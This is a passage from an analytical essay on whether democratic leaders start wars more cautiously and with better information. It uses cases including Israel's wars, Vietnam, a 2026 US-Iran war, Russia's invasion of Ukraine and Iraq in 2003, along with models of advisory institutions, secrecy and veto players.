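Individual cases matter a lot in this dispute because there are so few of them. Desch counts only sixteen wars started by democracies since 1815, and says that the statistical link between democracy, initiation and victory disappears if five of the cases he doubts are removed. He and Reiter therefore examined several decisions in detail. They disagreed about whether Józef Piłsudski, who made the decision in Poland's 1920 war with Soviet Russia, was a constrained democratic leader. Israel's elections were fully competitive, so its wars are a better test.

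In the Sinai War of 1956, Israel attacked Egypt under a secret agreement with Britain and France, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal. Reiter stresses that Israel had rejected earlier proposals to attack. In March 1955 David Ben-Gurion, then defense minister, proposed seizing the Gaza Strip, and the prime minister refused. In January 1956 Ben-Gurion, now prime minister himself, suggested an attack on Sinai, but opposition in the cabinet blocked it. By October Israel had a large shipment of French arms and two major powers on its side. The cabinet approved the attack, and every opposition party except the Communists supported it.

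Desch replies that Ben-Gurion brought the plan to the cabinet the night before the invasion, when it was too late to stop it. Only ten civilians had known of the plan three days earlier. Israel's leaders spoke publicly of the danger of another Holocaust, although Ben-Gurion and Dayan, then chief of staff, were privately confident of a quick victory.

Reiter argues that this kind of secrecy is compatible with the theory, since surprise improved Israel's odds and Ben-Gurion could not have hidden a defeat from voters. A covert operation is different, because a leader who expects to be able to deny it has less to lose. The timing of the war does seem to fit the theory, since Israel waited until its chances had improved. But it was the cabinet that had held Ben-Gurion back, and a ruling party's leadership could do the same in an autocracy.

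Reiter sees the Six-Day War of 1967 as a case of a democracy choosing a war it knew it could win. Israel attacked Egypt after Nasser closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel's generals were sure they would win, even if the Arab states struck first, and the cabinet voted 12 to 2 for war. Dayan's appointment as defense minister a few days earlier was so popular that organizers called off a mass protest in Jerusalem.

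Desch points out that the public did not know it. Many Israelis feared extermination, and he accuses the generals and their political allies of exploiting this fear to push a hesitant prime minister, Levi Eshkol, into war. If he is right, the army's confidence and the public's fear both favored an attack. Because p and C were both high, the careful version of the theory and the war-fever version predict the same decision, so the victory is not evidence for one over the other.

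Of the three cases, Lebanon in 1982 supports Desch most strongly. The defense minister, Ariel Sharon, wanted to drive the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) and the Syrian army out of Lebanon and install a friendly government in Beirut. At first the checks worked. The cabinet opposed his plan in December 1981, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin rejected another proposal in March. In May the cabinet backed a reduced version by 11 votes to 7, but Begin did not act on the vote because he thought the majority too small. After Palestinian gunmen shot Israel's ambassador in London on June 3, the cabinet voted 14 to 2 for an operation that would go forty kilometers into Lebanon and avoid fighting Syria.

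The war soon went beyond those limits. Reiter notes that the cabinet approved each expansion at Sharon's request. Desch relies on the Israeli journalists Ze'ev Schiff and Ehud Ya'ari, who concluded that Sharon had misled the ministers from the start and that the PLO knew more about his plan than the ministers did. Even in Reiter's account, the ministers lacked the military knowledge to question Sharon, and they ignored his deputy's warning that the invasion would lead to war with Syria.

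They also voted on a war with better odds than the one they got. A forty-kilometer advance was very likely to succeed, and 93 percent of Israelis in a June poll thought the war justified, some of them with reservations. The larger project was much less likely to succeed, and it never had to pass the same test. Sharon later lost his post, which was some punishment, but it came too late to affect the choice.

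### Vietnam

The American escalation in Vietnam is the most serious case against the theory, because officials correctly judged that victory was unlikely and went to war anyway.

Downes concludes from records of the decisions to escalate in Vietnam that top officials expected a costly stalemate. By December 1, 1964, Lyndon Johnson had decided to begin a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam and was waiting for an occasion. In February 1965, the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, provided one by attacking American forces at Pleiku. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, remarked that "Pleikus are streetcars", meaning that another would always come along. The United States then sent ground troops, and in July Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara recommended sending 175,000 by the end of the year and another 100,000 in 1966, while admitting that the enemy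 might settle in for a long war.

His explanation is domestic politics. Johnson believed that pulling out would cause a political backlash and destroy the Great Society, his program of social legislation. In the rule's terms, C was very high. The backlash over a withdrawal would also have begun at once, while the damage from a stalemate would have built up over years. A leader who worries mainly about the next year or two may prefer the stalemate even if it's worse in the end.

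Vice-President Hubert Humphrey saw the political danger differently. In a memo of February 17, 1965, he warned Johnson that the public did not understand why the country should run grave risks for South Vietnam, and that opposition would steadily mount if the United States became more deeply involved. Johnson responded by shutting him out of decisions on Vietnam. Three years later, setbacks in the war led Johnson to abandon his run for reelection. The theory was right that a leader would be punished for a failed war, but the prospect of punishment had not deterred Johnson.

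Reiter defends the theory on several grounds. It is debatable whether the United States started the war, because American leaders believed that North Vietnam had ordered the attack at Pleiku. Johnson's estimate of the odds was accurate, which suggests that he received sound advice. The decision was also popular. In a March 1965 poll, 85 percent of Americans favored either holding the line in South Vietnam or invading the North, and 15 percent favored withdrawal. The public was realistic about the prospects. In an August poll, only 14 percent expected an American victory. People also thought the stakes were high. In June, 79 percent agreed that the communists would take over the rest of Southeast Asia if the United States did not stand firm. Reiter concludes that leaders and voters knowingly accepted poor odds for a large prize.

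Downes disputes most of this. American aircraft were the first to attack another state, which makes the United States the initiator under the Correlates of War project's test. He also rejects polls taken after the bombing began, because people tend to rally round a president once fighting starts. Approval of Johnson's handling of Vietnam rose from 41 to 60 percent after the February 1965 strikes. Before the bombing, in late August 1964, only 6 percent named Vietnam as the country's most important problem. The following January, 40 percent wanted to hold the line, 23 percent wanted to negotiate and get out, and 17 percent wanted to carry the war to the North.

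Reiter thinks Downes exaggerates the rally effect, and cites a poll from July 1964, before any American strikes, in which 35 percent wanted all-out victory and another 25 percent wanted to hold the line. The wording of the questions clearly mattered. In mid-February 1965, 83 percent supported the bombing and 75 percent supported trying to negotiate a settlement, so many people must have wanted both. These polls do not show that the public pushed Johnson into war or that it would have stopped him. Johnson himself had doubts about the support, and compared it to a promise to jump off a building, which people may take back once they find out how high it is.

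Johnson also avoided testing whether the public would accept poor odds in war for a large potential gain. His administration never announced the change from single reprisals to continuous bombing. In April 1965 he secretly allowed Marines to move from guarding bases to active combat, which a State Department spokesman disclosed in June. In July he announced 50,000 more troops, although he had approved 100,000. He would have had less reason to hide the escalation if he had been confident that the public would accept those odds.

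Reiter's best reply is that a theory about probabilities can survive an exception. He also objects that Downes has no example in which public consent and fear of electoral punishment would lead a leader to different choices. But Vietnam is such an example if, as Reiter says, the escalation was popular and the war was unlikely to succeed. Fear of being punished for a failed war should have kept Johnson from escalating, but he escalated because he feared looking weak.

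The theory seems to work best for wars that a leader can decline without losing much political support. Once an elected leader has tied national prestige to an ally or a threat, voters may punish a retreat as well as a defeat.

### The war with Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel, both led by elected governments, went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, beginning with strikes on its leadership. Iran had spent two decades preparing for such strikes by spreading command among local units that could fight on without orders from the top, according to *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026). Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil leaves the Persian Gulf.

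President Trump declared a deal with Iran "complete" in June. The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026) reported that the interim agreement took effect on June 18, when the United States said it had lifted its naval blockade and tankers began to pass through the strait. Key issues were still unresolved, and within ten days the two sides were attacking each other again. They then agreed to stop. The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026) reported at the end of the month that Gulf allies had lost faith in the US security guarantee.

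By August, two rounds of diplomacy had paused the fighting but produced no lasting settlement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). On August 20, MacCammon's *The Iran peace deal expires* (2026) said the war had become a standoff over the Strait of Hormuz, with no agreement left to restrain it.

The war had not ended by early December. *Iran Calls the Blockade an Act of War. Now It's Testing It* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift, reports that the American blockade is back, although Washington says the war is over. It also reports that a senior Iranian security official called the blockade an act of war on November 30 and said Iran was ready to break it. Iran claims that ships are striking mines despite American protection, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Trump has said new Israeli strikes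 would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

American military success has not brought political success. Schmitt (2026) judges in *The Iran War* that the United States has prevailed in nearly every engagement but is losing the war. Shuker and Milburn think that Iran negotiated in June from a stronger position than it had held before the war. *What the Iran War Has Taught Us* (Outside the Beltway, 2026) quotes the strategist Eliot Cohen, who estimates that the war has used up more than a quarter of American stocks of certain key weapons and says that allies refused to give even passive support.

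These are the views of critics, and a later settlement could still look better for Washington. It is also too early to record a result by the usual test, which is whether a side achieved its military goals. But elected leaders started this war with overwhelming force and have not ended it after nine months, which does not fit the quick, safe victory that the theory leads us to expect.

The war with Iran can be read as a failure of democratic caution. It began eight months before the midterm elections, when a president should have been especially wary of a long conflict that could disrupt the supply of oil. The administration probably overrated its chances. Shuker and Milburn report that two officials familiar with the early planning told NBC News the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait. If so, requiring a high chance of success was no protection, because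 a leader who demands an 80 percent chance will still attack if the estimate is 90 percent and the true figure is 40. The war's aims also made its odds harder to estimate, since it is much easier to work out the chance of destroying a list of targets than the chance of achieving aims that keep changing. Israel wanted to eliminate Iran's nuclear program and destroy its ally Hezbollah, while Washington concentrated on Iran's military forces and its support for armed groups in the region, and changed its objectives as the war went on.

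Another reading is that the United States had checks that could have prevented the mistake, but its leaders did not use them. Decades earlier, the American military had identified Hormuz as the main risk of a war with Iran, so a skeptical congressional committee would have known what to ask. Legislative constraints on the president had already fallen sharply in V-Dem's ratings for 2025, and in January 2026 the administration seized Venezuela's president without consulting Congress. If it also decided on war with Iran without consulting Congress, the war is poor evidence about how constrained democracies behave, because the constraints were not applied.

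That defense has a weakness. Desch argued in 2011, with Lebanon and the 2003 invasion of Iraq in mind, that a mature democracy can go to war by undemocratic means. If leaders can set the checks aside whenever they want a war badly enough, formal checks are a poor guide to which wars a country will start. Reiter came close to agreeing with his critics on the remedy, ending the exchange by observing that they blame bad wars on secrecy and manipulation, which is a reason to want more open debate.

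The threshold rule suggests a further explanation, which fits either reading. If elections make leaders careful by threatening their jobs, the effect should be weakest for presidents who cannot run again. Trump is in his second term, so voters cannot remove him at the next presidential election. A defeat might lose his party seats and damage his reputation, but his D is lower than it would have been in a first term. Johnson had more to lose because he could have run again in 1968.

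## Whether open government gives leaders better information

A leader who insists on an 80 percent chance of victory still has to estimate the chance. Reiter thinks elected leaders do this better, for two reasons. First, a free press and open debate expose weak arguments, a process political scientists call the marketplace of ideas. Second, generals in a democracy are more likely to have been promoted on merit, and can tell a leader unwelcome things without fearing for their careers or lives.

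Bad information makes a leader lose more often even if the errors cancel out on average. The 90 percent win rate for an elected leader with a threshold of 0.8 assumed exact estimates. Suppose instead that the estimates are 0.3 too high half the time and 0.3 too low the other half. The leader never attacks when the estimate is too low, because even a certain victory looks like a 0.7 chance, so every war the leader starts follows an overestimate. When the estimate is too high, the leader attacks if the true chance is above 0.5, which lowers the win rate to 75 percent.

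A perfectly informed autocrat with a threshold of 0.5 does equally well, so a gap in win rates cannot show whether democracies benefit from their leaders' fear of voters or from better information. To find out, researchers have to look at what leaders knew and how they learned it.

### Where bad news gets lost

Officials who fear punishment may not give their leaders accurate information. The Soviet state executed the civil servants in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked their results. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* cites this case as an extreme example of what can happen without checks on power. The officials who ran the next census, in 1939, produced a figure that Stalin could accept.

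Fear affects what officials look for as well as what they report. In ChinaTalk's interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, the political scientist Tyler Jost says that officials whom a leader has cut out of decisions try to find out what the leader thinks and then look for facts that support it. If they can't do either, they write something bland enough to be safe whatever happens. Jost says people like good news and don't discount it enough, so the leader ends up in an echo chamber. A perfectly rational leader would discount such reports and be no worse off than one who decided alone.

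Choosing advisers for loyalty makes a leader's information worse. Loyalists have little to rely on except the leader's trust, so they have more reason to avoid contradicting the leader than experts, who can point to their records. Even accurate reports may stay inside one ministry, so that generals plan for a neighbor to fight alone when the diplomats know its ally will intervene. Only outsiders can then catch the mistake, and in most autocracies journalists and opposition politicians take a serious risk if they try.

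### The dictator's dilemma

The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say what they think. A ruler who can punish anyone therefore has trouble telling supporters from people waiting for a chance to strike, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the "dictator's dilemma." More repression makes people's praise even less informative. In Wintrobe's account, dictators respond by also buying loyalty, and they overpay the army and other groups they depend on because they never know how much is enough.

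*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) shows why a dictator might avoid the cleverest advisers. An adviser who is good at judging situations is also good at judging which plots against the dictator will succeed.

Suppose half of all plots against a ruler are strong and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and succeed 10% of the time. An adviser gains 1 by joining a plot that succeeds, loses 2 by joining one that fails, and gets 0 by staying loyal. Advisers who cannot tell strong plots from weak ones stay loyal, because with even odds of success they would lose 0.5 on average by joining. Advisers who can tell them apart join only the strong plots and gain 0.7 on average from each. In this invented example, the advisers who judge risk best are the ones who betray the ruler, and they do so when betrayal is most likely to succeed.

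Harsher punishment has a limited effect because a ruler can punish plotters only after surviving the plot. A ruler survives a strong plot one time in ten, so the penalty for a failed plot would have to rise from 2 to more than 9 to keep the able adviser loyal. A secure ruler, who faces only weak plots, can safely hire able advisers. Egorov and Sonin therefore expect weak and vulnerable rulers to be the ones who settle for mediocre advisers.

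*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a co-author's article in The Moscow Times, calls the paper a "toy model" that is useful for seeing roughly how things work but too simple for precise forecasts. The paper also assumes that the skill a ruler needs abroad is the one that makes an adviser dangerous at home. That may be true of a spy chief but is less obviously true of an expert on Ukrainian public opinion.

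### Jost's comparison of advisory institutions

Jost's book *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) tests whether the way leaders organize advice affects how their crises turn out. He distinguishes three common arrangements. In integrated institutions, diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officials take part in the leader's decisions and can check one another's reports. In siloed institutions, each agency reports to the leader but shares little with the others. In fragmented institutions, the leader decides largely without these agencies.

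Jost classified the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and compared how often states with each type achieved their goals in international crises. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro 2025), a review of Jost's book, reports that states with integrated institutions did better, and that the type of institution predicted results better than regime type did. *Decision by Design* (Jost 2018) used an earlier version of the data, which covered 857 advisory and coordinating bodies and 5,339 leaders, ministers and senior intelligence advisers. It found that states with stronger bodies got into fewer crises.

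Comparing China at different times is especially useful because the regime and even the leader stayed the same. In 1962 Mao Zedong learned that Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader in Taiwan, was preparing to invade the mainland. The foreign ministry and the military both took part in the discussions. The diplomats suspected that Chiang was acting without American support, and they asked the Americans through the two countries' ambassadors in Warsaw. President Kennedy personally approved the reply, which made clear that Washington was not behind an attack. Mao mobilized troops but did not use force.

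By 1969 Mao had purged much of the bureaucracy in the Cultural Revolution and was making decisions with far fewer people. In March he ordered Chinese troops to ambush Soviet forces on the border, expecting Moscow to back off. Moscow escalated instead. By August it had escalated on a second front too, and by autumn it was making veiled nuclear threats. Jost told ChinaTalk that Soviet records from before March show no sign of a planned attack, so the ambush had provoked the escalation Mao feared.

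The catastrophic famine Mao had just presided over may also have made him more cautious in 1962, whatever his diplomats told him. But the pattern continued under Deng Xiaoping, who invaded Vietnam in 1979 to teach it a lesson. People were afraid to speak frankly in meetings, so Deng learned how weak his army was mostly through informal channels, and only in January, shortly before the invasion, when he had already committed himself.

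Jost's examples include democratic leaders who consulted their advisers through formal channels and others who bypassed them. India's prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru sidelined his defense advisers before the 1962 war with China, which India lost. In the United States, Eisenhower worked through the National Security Council, while Lyndon Johnson moved the real decisions to private Tuesday lunches because he thought the Council leaked. Jost blames the lunches for the escalation in Vietnam, but this is hard to reconcile with Downes's evidence that Johnson's advisers expected a stalemate and went ahead anyway.

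Mastro objects more broadly that the case studies are meant to show that officials had the information that would have prevented the mistake, but before a crisis that information is usually incomplete, and officials disagree about what it means. Leaders can also receive an accurate report and fit it to what they already believe. Another difficulty is that leaders choose their own institutions. Jost finds that leaders shut officials out when they feel threatened by those officials and care mainly about domestic politics. Such leaders might make mistakes abroad under any institutions.

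The result for regime type understates democracy's effect if democracy makes integrated institutions more likely, because some of that effect is then counted as the effect of the institutions. Jost thinks autocracy creates more opportunities for bad arrangements, because autocrats have to worry about what their officials may do during a succession or after their death. His evidence weakens the idea that elections are enough to inform a leader, but they may still help.

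Jost thinks China's current system is siloed. The armed forces report to Xi Jinping through the Central Military Commission, and civilian agencies have little chance to check what the military tells him. Xi's dismissals of ministers and generals have probably made officials more afraid to speak, but the direct evidence comes from low-ranking officials, and outsiders know little about what happens at the top.

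Mastro sees President Trump's second administration moving toward fragmented institutions. Jost was more cautious early in the term. He noted that Trump had kept the National Security Council, but called the way the administration reorganized the foreign aid agency USAID a warning sign. Mastro's review came out six months before the war with Iran, in which U.S. officials reportedly underestimated Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz.

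### Growth figures and night-time lights

False information inside a government is hard to measure, but economists can estimate the accuracy of some of what it publishes. Richer places are usually brighter at night, and a government cannot easily fake satellite measurements of that light. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared growth in official GDP with growth in night-time light. The same increase in light corresponded to more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent.

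At that rate, a government whose economy actually grows by 4 percent a year reports growth of 5.4 percent. After twenty years, the economy is about 2.2 times its original size, but almost 2.9 times according to official figures.

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, an early draft by Martinez (2017), found that the extra GDP autocracies reported for a given amount of light was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. Governments gain more by exaggerating at these times. This is a reason to doubt that autocracies' economies simply produce more income for the same light, because a difference in economic structure would not vary with the incentive to exaggerate.

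Democracies also overstate their economic growth, and voters evidently don't detect all of the exaggeration. The economist Chan and co-authors used the same kind of satellite data and found that in democracies, overstating growth by 1 percent preceded a rise of about 0.5 percent in the share of voters who intended to support the incumbent. The result held after they allowed for differences in checks on the executive.

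For decisions about war, the main weakness of this evidence is that it shows what governments tell other people. A ruler can publish a false figure and privately keep the true one. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he ignored his province's GDP figures and looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. A ruler will find fewer substitutes for a general's honest opinion of the army.

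### Russia's decision to invade Ukraine

Vladimir Putin sent the Russian army into Ukraine on February 24, 2022, expecting a short war. A November 2022 report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, concluded that the Russian plan allowed ten days for the invasion and aimed to make annexation possible by August. A Ukrainian general co-wrote the report, and it relied heavily on Ukrainian records, but its account fits the way Russian columns drove toward Kyiv, as if they expected little resistance.

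A branch of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, was largely responsible for assessing Ukrainian politics. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2022, citing Ukrainian and Western security officials, that the FSB had assured the Kremlin that Ukraine's government would fall quickly. Its officers were confident enough to tell informants in Kyiv to leave the city but not take their house keys. Yet polls conducted for the FSB had found many Ukrainians ready to resist. If the report is right, someone in the service had accurate information that was lost or softened as it moved up the hierarchy. Nobody outside the Kremlin has established how much of it Putin saw.

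Few others had the chance to correct the estimate. The same British study found that even deputy heads of branches in the General Staff learned of the plan only days before the invasion, and that combat units got their orders only hours before. The *Financial Times* reported that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, learned of the invasion in a telephone call that night.

On February 21, Russian state television broadcast a meeting of Putin's Security Council about whether to recognize two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, first suggested giving diplomacy one last chance. Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin then stammered that he supported making the regions part of Russia, and Putin replied that they were not discussing that. Naryshkin seems unlikely to have volunteered that the war plan was unsound.

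In the best-known official statement about Putin's advisers, the White House said on March 30, 2022 that they were too afraid to tell him how badly the army was doing. The US government had an interest in embarrassing him. The statement was also about the weeks after the invasion, so it does not show what they told him before he decided to invade.

At least two pieces of evidence count against explaining the invasion purely as an information failure. First, accurate warnings were public. On February 3 a Moscow military weekly published an article by Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired General Staff colonel, who ridiculed the idea that Ukrainians would welcome Russian troops or that a few days of strikes would decide the war. Second, Reuters reported that Putin's aide Dmitry Kozak had negotiated a provisional deal to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and that Putin rejected it. The Kremlin denied this.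 If the report is true, Putin turned down a chance to get part of what he said he wanted without a full-scale war, perhaps because he wanted much more. Better reports about Ukrainian morale would not necessarily have changed his decision.

American officials predicted the invasion correctly but made much the same mistake about the fighting. General Mark Milley reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency later admitted that he had wrongly questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight. Because an open system with excellent sources also overrated the Russian army, I am less inclined to blame the whole error on autocracy. Autocracy probably contributed most at the next stage, when almost nobody could ask Putin what would happen if the ten-day plan failed.

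### Iraq in 2003 and the Atlantic in 1941

The United States had a free press and an elected opposition in 2002, but still went to war with Iraq over weapons that did not exist. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argued in a 2004 article that open public debate should have exposed the error. The Bush administration claimed that Saddam Hussein was working with al-Qaeda, was close to a nuclear weapon and could not be deterred. Kaufmann thought prewar evidence was enough to discredit all three claims.

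Much of that evidence came from the government itself. The intelligence agencies' main estimate, from October 2002, recorded a dissent by the State Department's analysts, who did not think the evidence clearly showed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. The Energy Department's experts doubted that Iraq had bought its aluminum tubes to enrich uranium. The public version of the estimate made the disagreement look smaller than it was, and few senators appear to have read the full text. On March 7, 2003, thirteen days before the invasion began, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger were not authentic.

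Kaufmann attributes this to advantages that presidents have in foreign policy but lack at home. They control the intelligence agencies, so they can choose which findings to release, and people tend to defer to them on national security. The press, outside experts and the opposition party all challenged the claims too weakly, and the shock of September 11 made skepticism politically risky. In a domestic debate, such as one about school funding, false claims are easier to catch because parents can see the schools.

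Reiter's theory can be partly defended here because it is about the odds of winning, and American officials were right that they would beat the Iraqi army. Baghdad fell in three weeks. They were wrong about the size of the threat and the difficulty of the occupation. But a leader needs to know both to decide whether a war is worth fighting, and the marketplace of ideas is supposed to help with policy in general.

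The army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, warned the Senate in February 2003 that occupying Iraq might need several hundred thousand soldiers. The deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, publicly dismissed the figure as far too high. In *Shaping Strategy* (2008), Risa Brooks uses the planning for postwar Iraq to show that advice can fail even when civilians are firmly in control. In her account, advice is best when politicians clearly dominate the military and the two broadly agree. If they disagree, dominant politicians can ignore the officers, as they did in 2003. Advice is worse still when they disagree and neither side dominates, because each has reason to hide information from the other.

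Brooks uses Egypt as an example of both the worst case and a recovery. Before the 1967 war, President Nasser and the army's commander, Abdel Hakim Amer, were rivals for power, and Nasser had a poor idea of what the army could do. By 1973, President Anwar Sadat had gained control of the officers. He planned a limited crossing of the Suez Canal that suited the army's abilities, and the crossing succeeded. Egypt was an autocracy in both years, so it improved its military advice without becoming more open.

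John Schuessler's 2010 article raises a different problem for the theory, because he thinks President Franklin Roosevelt's deception of the public served the country. In September 1941 a German submarine fired torpedoes at the USS *Greer*. Roosevelt called the attack unprovoked and announced that American ships would shoot at German vessels in waters under American protection. He left out that the *Greer* had been tracking the submarine and reporting its position to a British aircraft, which had dropped depth charges on it. Schuessler argues that Roosevelt wanted to bring a reluctant public closer to a war he considered necessary, and that open debate would have delayed American entry.

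Reiter has written a rebuttal to Schuessler. The deception also achieved less than Schuessler's argument seems to need. Two months after the *Greer* incident, the House narrowly agreed, by 212 votes to 194, to let armed American merchant ships sail into the war zone. The United States entered the war only after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war on it. Still, if most people now think Roosevelt was right about Germany, it is awkward to treat public consent as a reliable test of whether a war is wise.

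### Plans that need secrecy

Reiter accepts that open debate can ruin a surprise attack, a new weapon or a secret agreement with an ally by revealing it, and that secrecy shuts out many of the people who might notice a flaw. He calls this a real dilemma for his theory.

In April 1961, the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. Reiter and Stam think covert operations like this often fail because so few people can criticize them beforehand. The secrecy did not achieve surprise either. Castro knew that an invasion was coming, partly from the American press. Kennedy later told an editor of *The New York Times* that the paper would have saved him from a colossal mistake if it had printed more about the operation. Russia's plan to invade Ukraine in 2022 had a similar defect, since Washington was announcing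 the invasion to the world while Russian officers still thought they were on exercises.

Whether secrecy helps a leader depends on how much surprise improves a plan's chance of success and how many bad plans a debate would stop. Suppose there are 100 war plans, 80 sound and 20 seriously flawed. A sound plan succeeds 80 percent of the time with surprise and 70 percent without it, while a flawed one succeeds 20 percent of the time either way. If critics see the plans, they spot half of the flawed ones, and the leader drops those.

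| Who reviews the plans | Wars fought | Wins | Defeats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the leader's circle | 100 | 68 | 32 | 68% |
| The public, so surprise is lost | 90 | 58 | 32 | 64% |
| A committee that keeps the secret | 90 | 66 | 24 | 73% |

With these numbers, open debate produces ten fewer victories than secrecy and no fewer defeats. If 40 of the 100 plans were flawed, open debate would do better than secrecy, with ten fewer defeats and a slightly higher win rate. The committee does best in both cases, provided that its members are independent enough to object and don't leak.

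Michael Colaresi, in *Democracy Declassified* (2014), argues that democracies can get most of the benefit of secrecy without giving up accountability, mainly by reviewing secret decisions afterward. Leaders may keep a secret while it matters, but they know that legislators can later investigate, that freedom of information laws will eventually release the records, and that the press may publish what it finds. This discourages leaders from abusing secrecy and gives the public a reason to trust them with it, which makes it easier for leaders to raise support and money. Colaresi reports that democracies with stronger oversight of national security do better in international disputes than democracies with weaker oversight.

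That comparison is more useful for judging checks on power than one between democracies and autocracies, because all the countries in it hold elections. But countries with strong oversight also tend to be rich and stable and to have many allies, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of oversight.

Iraq is a hard test for his argument, since both houses of Congress had intelligence committees with access to secret material. They did not stop the war, though in 2004 the Senate committee exposed many of the intelligence failures. Britain's main inquiry reported in 2016, nine years after Tony Blair left office. The next government may learn something from an investigation that late, but the leader making the decision is unlikely to worry about it.

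Israel did better after the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in 1973. A commission of inquiry reported within months, and its findings ended the careers of the chief of staff and the head of military intelligence. It also recommended that other agencies produce their own assessments, to end the army's near monopoly on warning. Military intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. Hamas still took Israel by surprise on October 7, 2023, although analysts had obtained its attack plan more than a year earlier and at least one had warned that Hamas was training to carry it out. Benjamin Netanyahu's government resisted an independent state commission of inquiry for the next two years.

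## Whether checks on power slow decisions, and what delay costs

A review that might improve a decision also takes time, which an enemy can use. The complaint that democracies are slow in war covers four kinds of delay: the time needed to decide what to do, to obtain any votes, money or legal permission the decision requires, to move forces, and to correct mistakes.

The main effects of checks on power are that a legislature can hold up a war, and a free press and elections may force leaders to drop a failing policy sooner than they would like. How fast forces move depends more on ships, roads and stockpiles than on these checks. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, President George H. W. Bush decided within days to send troops to Saudi Arabia. Congress did not authorize war until January 12, 1991, five days before the bombing began. Waiting for the vote delayed very little, because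 the armored divisions Bush had ordered from Germany in November were still arriving.

### Why more veto players make policy harder to change

The political scientist George Tsebelis explained in *Veto Players* (2002) that a policy change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the present policy. Adding a veto player therefore either shrinks the set of possible changes or leaves it the same.

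Suppose a country spends 2 percent of its income on defense, and each player wants spending as close as possible to its own ideal. A president whose ideal is 4 percent will accept anything from 2 to 6. A legislature whose ideal is 3 percent will accept anything from 2 to 4, so the two can agree on an increase. A coalition partner whose ideal is 1.5 percent will accept only 1 to 2 percent, so if its consent is also required, no change is possible. If the partner's ideal were 3.5 percent, its veto would make no difference.

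So the speed of a decision depends on how much the veto players disagree as well as how many there are. The day after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor, Congress declared war with a single dissenting vote.

Veto players can block good changes as well as bad ones, though they do filter out bad proposals if they can recognize them. Suppose a proposal needs approval from three bodies that vote independently, and each approves 90 percent of sound proposals and 50 percent of unsound ones. Together they let through 73 percent of the sound proposals and only about 13 percent of the unsound ones. That seems worthwhile before a war, but once the country is fighting, withdrawal is the change that needs approval. If withdrawal is the sound choice, the three bodies will block it 27 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a single body.

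Tsebelis also argued that officials and judges gain freedom when veto players disagree, because legislators cannot unite to overrule them. A divided legislature may therefore leave a president freer to use force.

### When waiting is worth it

Suppose the right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. A leader who acts at once has a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly, and one who waits has a 75 percent chance. If d is the cost of the delay:

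value of acting now = 0.60 × 100 = 60

value of waiting = 0.75 × 100 − d = 75 − d

Suppose acting now is worth 60 and waiting is worth 75 minus any loss from the delay. The leader should wait if that loss is less than 15 and act if it is more. For example, waiting is worth 65 if the loss is 10, but only 55 if it is 20.

Delay usually does more harm the longer it lasts. If each day does 2 units of harm and the same advice is worth between 10 and 20 units whenever it arrives, a five-day review is worth having and a ten-day review is not. A standing committee whose members already have access to secrets might therefore be useful where a new commission would be too slow. If a leader would ignore the review's findings, any delay does harm without any benefit.

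Delay usually does less harm when a government is deciding whether to attack a country that is not about to attack, or how to respond to an unclear incident. On August 4, 1964, the crew of an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them. Their commander soon cabled that many of the contacts looked doubtful and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes the same day. Historians now think the attack almost certainly never happened, and the United States would have lost little by waiting a week to find out. Three days after the report, Congress gave Johnson open-ended authority to use force, with only two senators opposed, and did not repeal that authority until 1971.

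Delay is dangerous when enemy tanks have broken through the front or a mobile missile launcher is about to move. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, delay carried both a risk and a benefit. John F. Kennedy took six days to choose a blockade over the air strike that many of his advisers first preferred, and Soviet crews kept working on the missile sites in the meantime. But an attack would have been more dangerous than the Americans knew, because Cuba held over 40,000 Soviet troops, about four times the American estimate, and some had short-range nuclear weapons. The case supports taking time to decide, but not necessarily giving more people a veto, because Kennedy deliberated with a small group he had picked himself and told congressional leaders only shortly before he announced the blockade.

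### Crises and the Second World War

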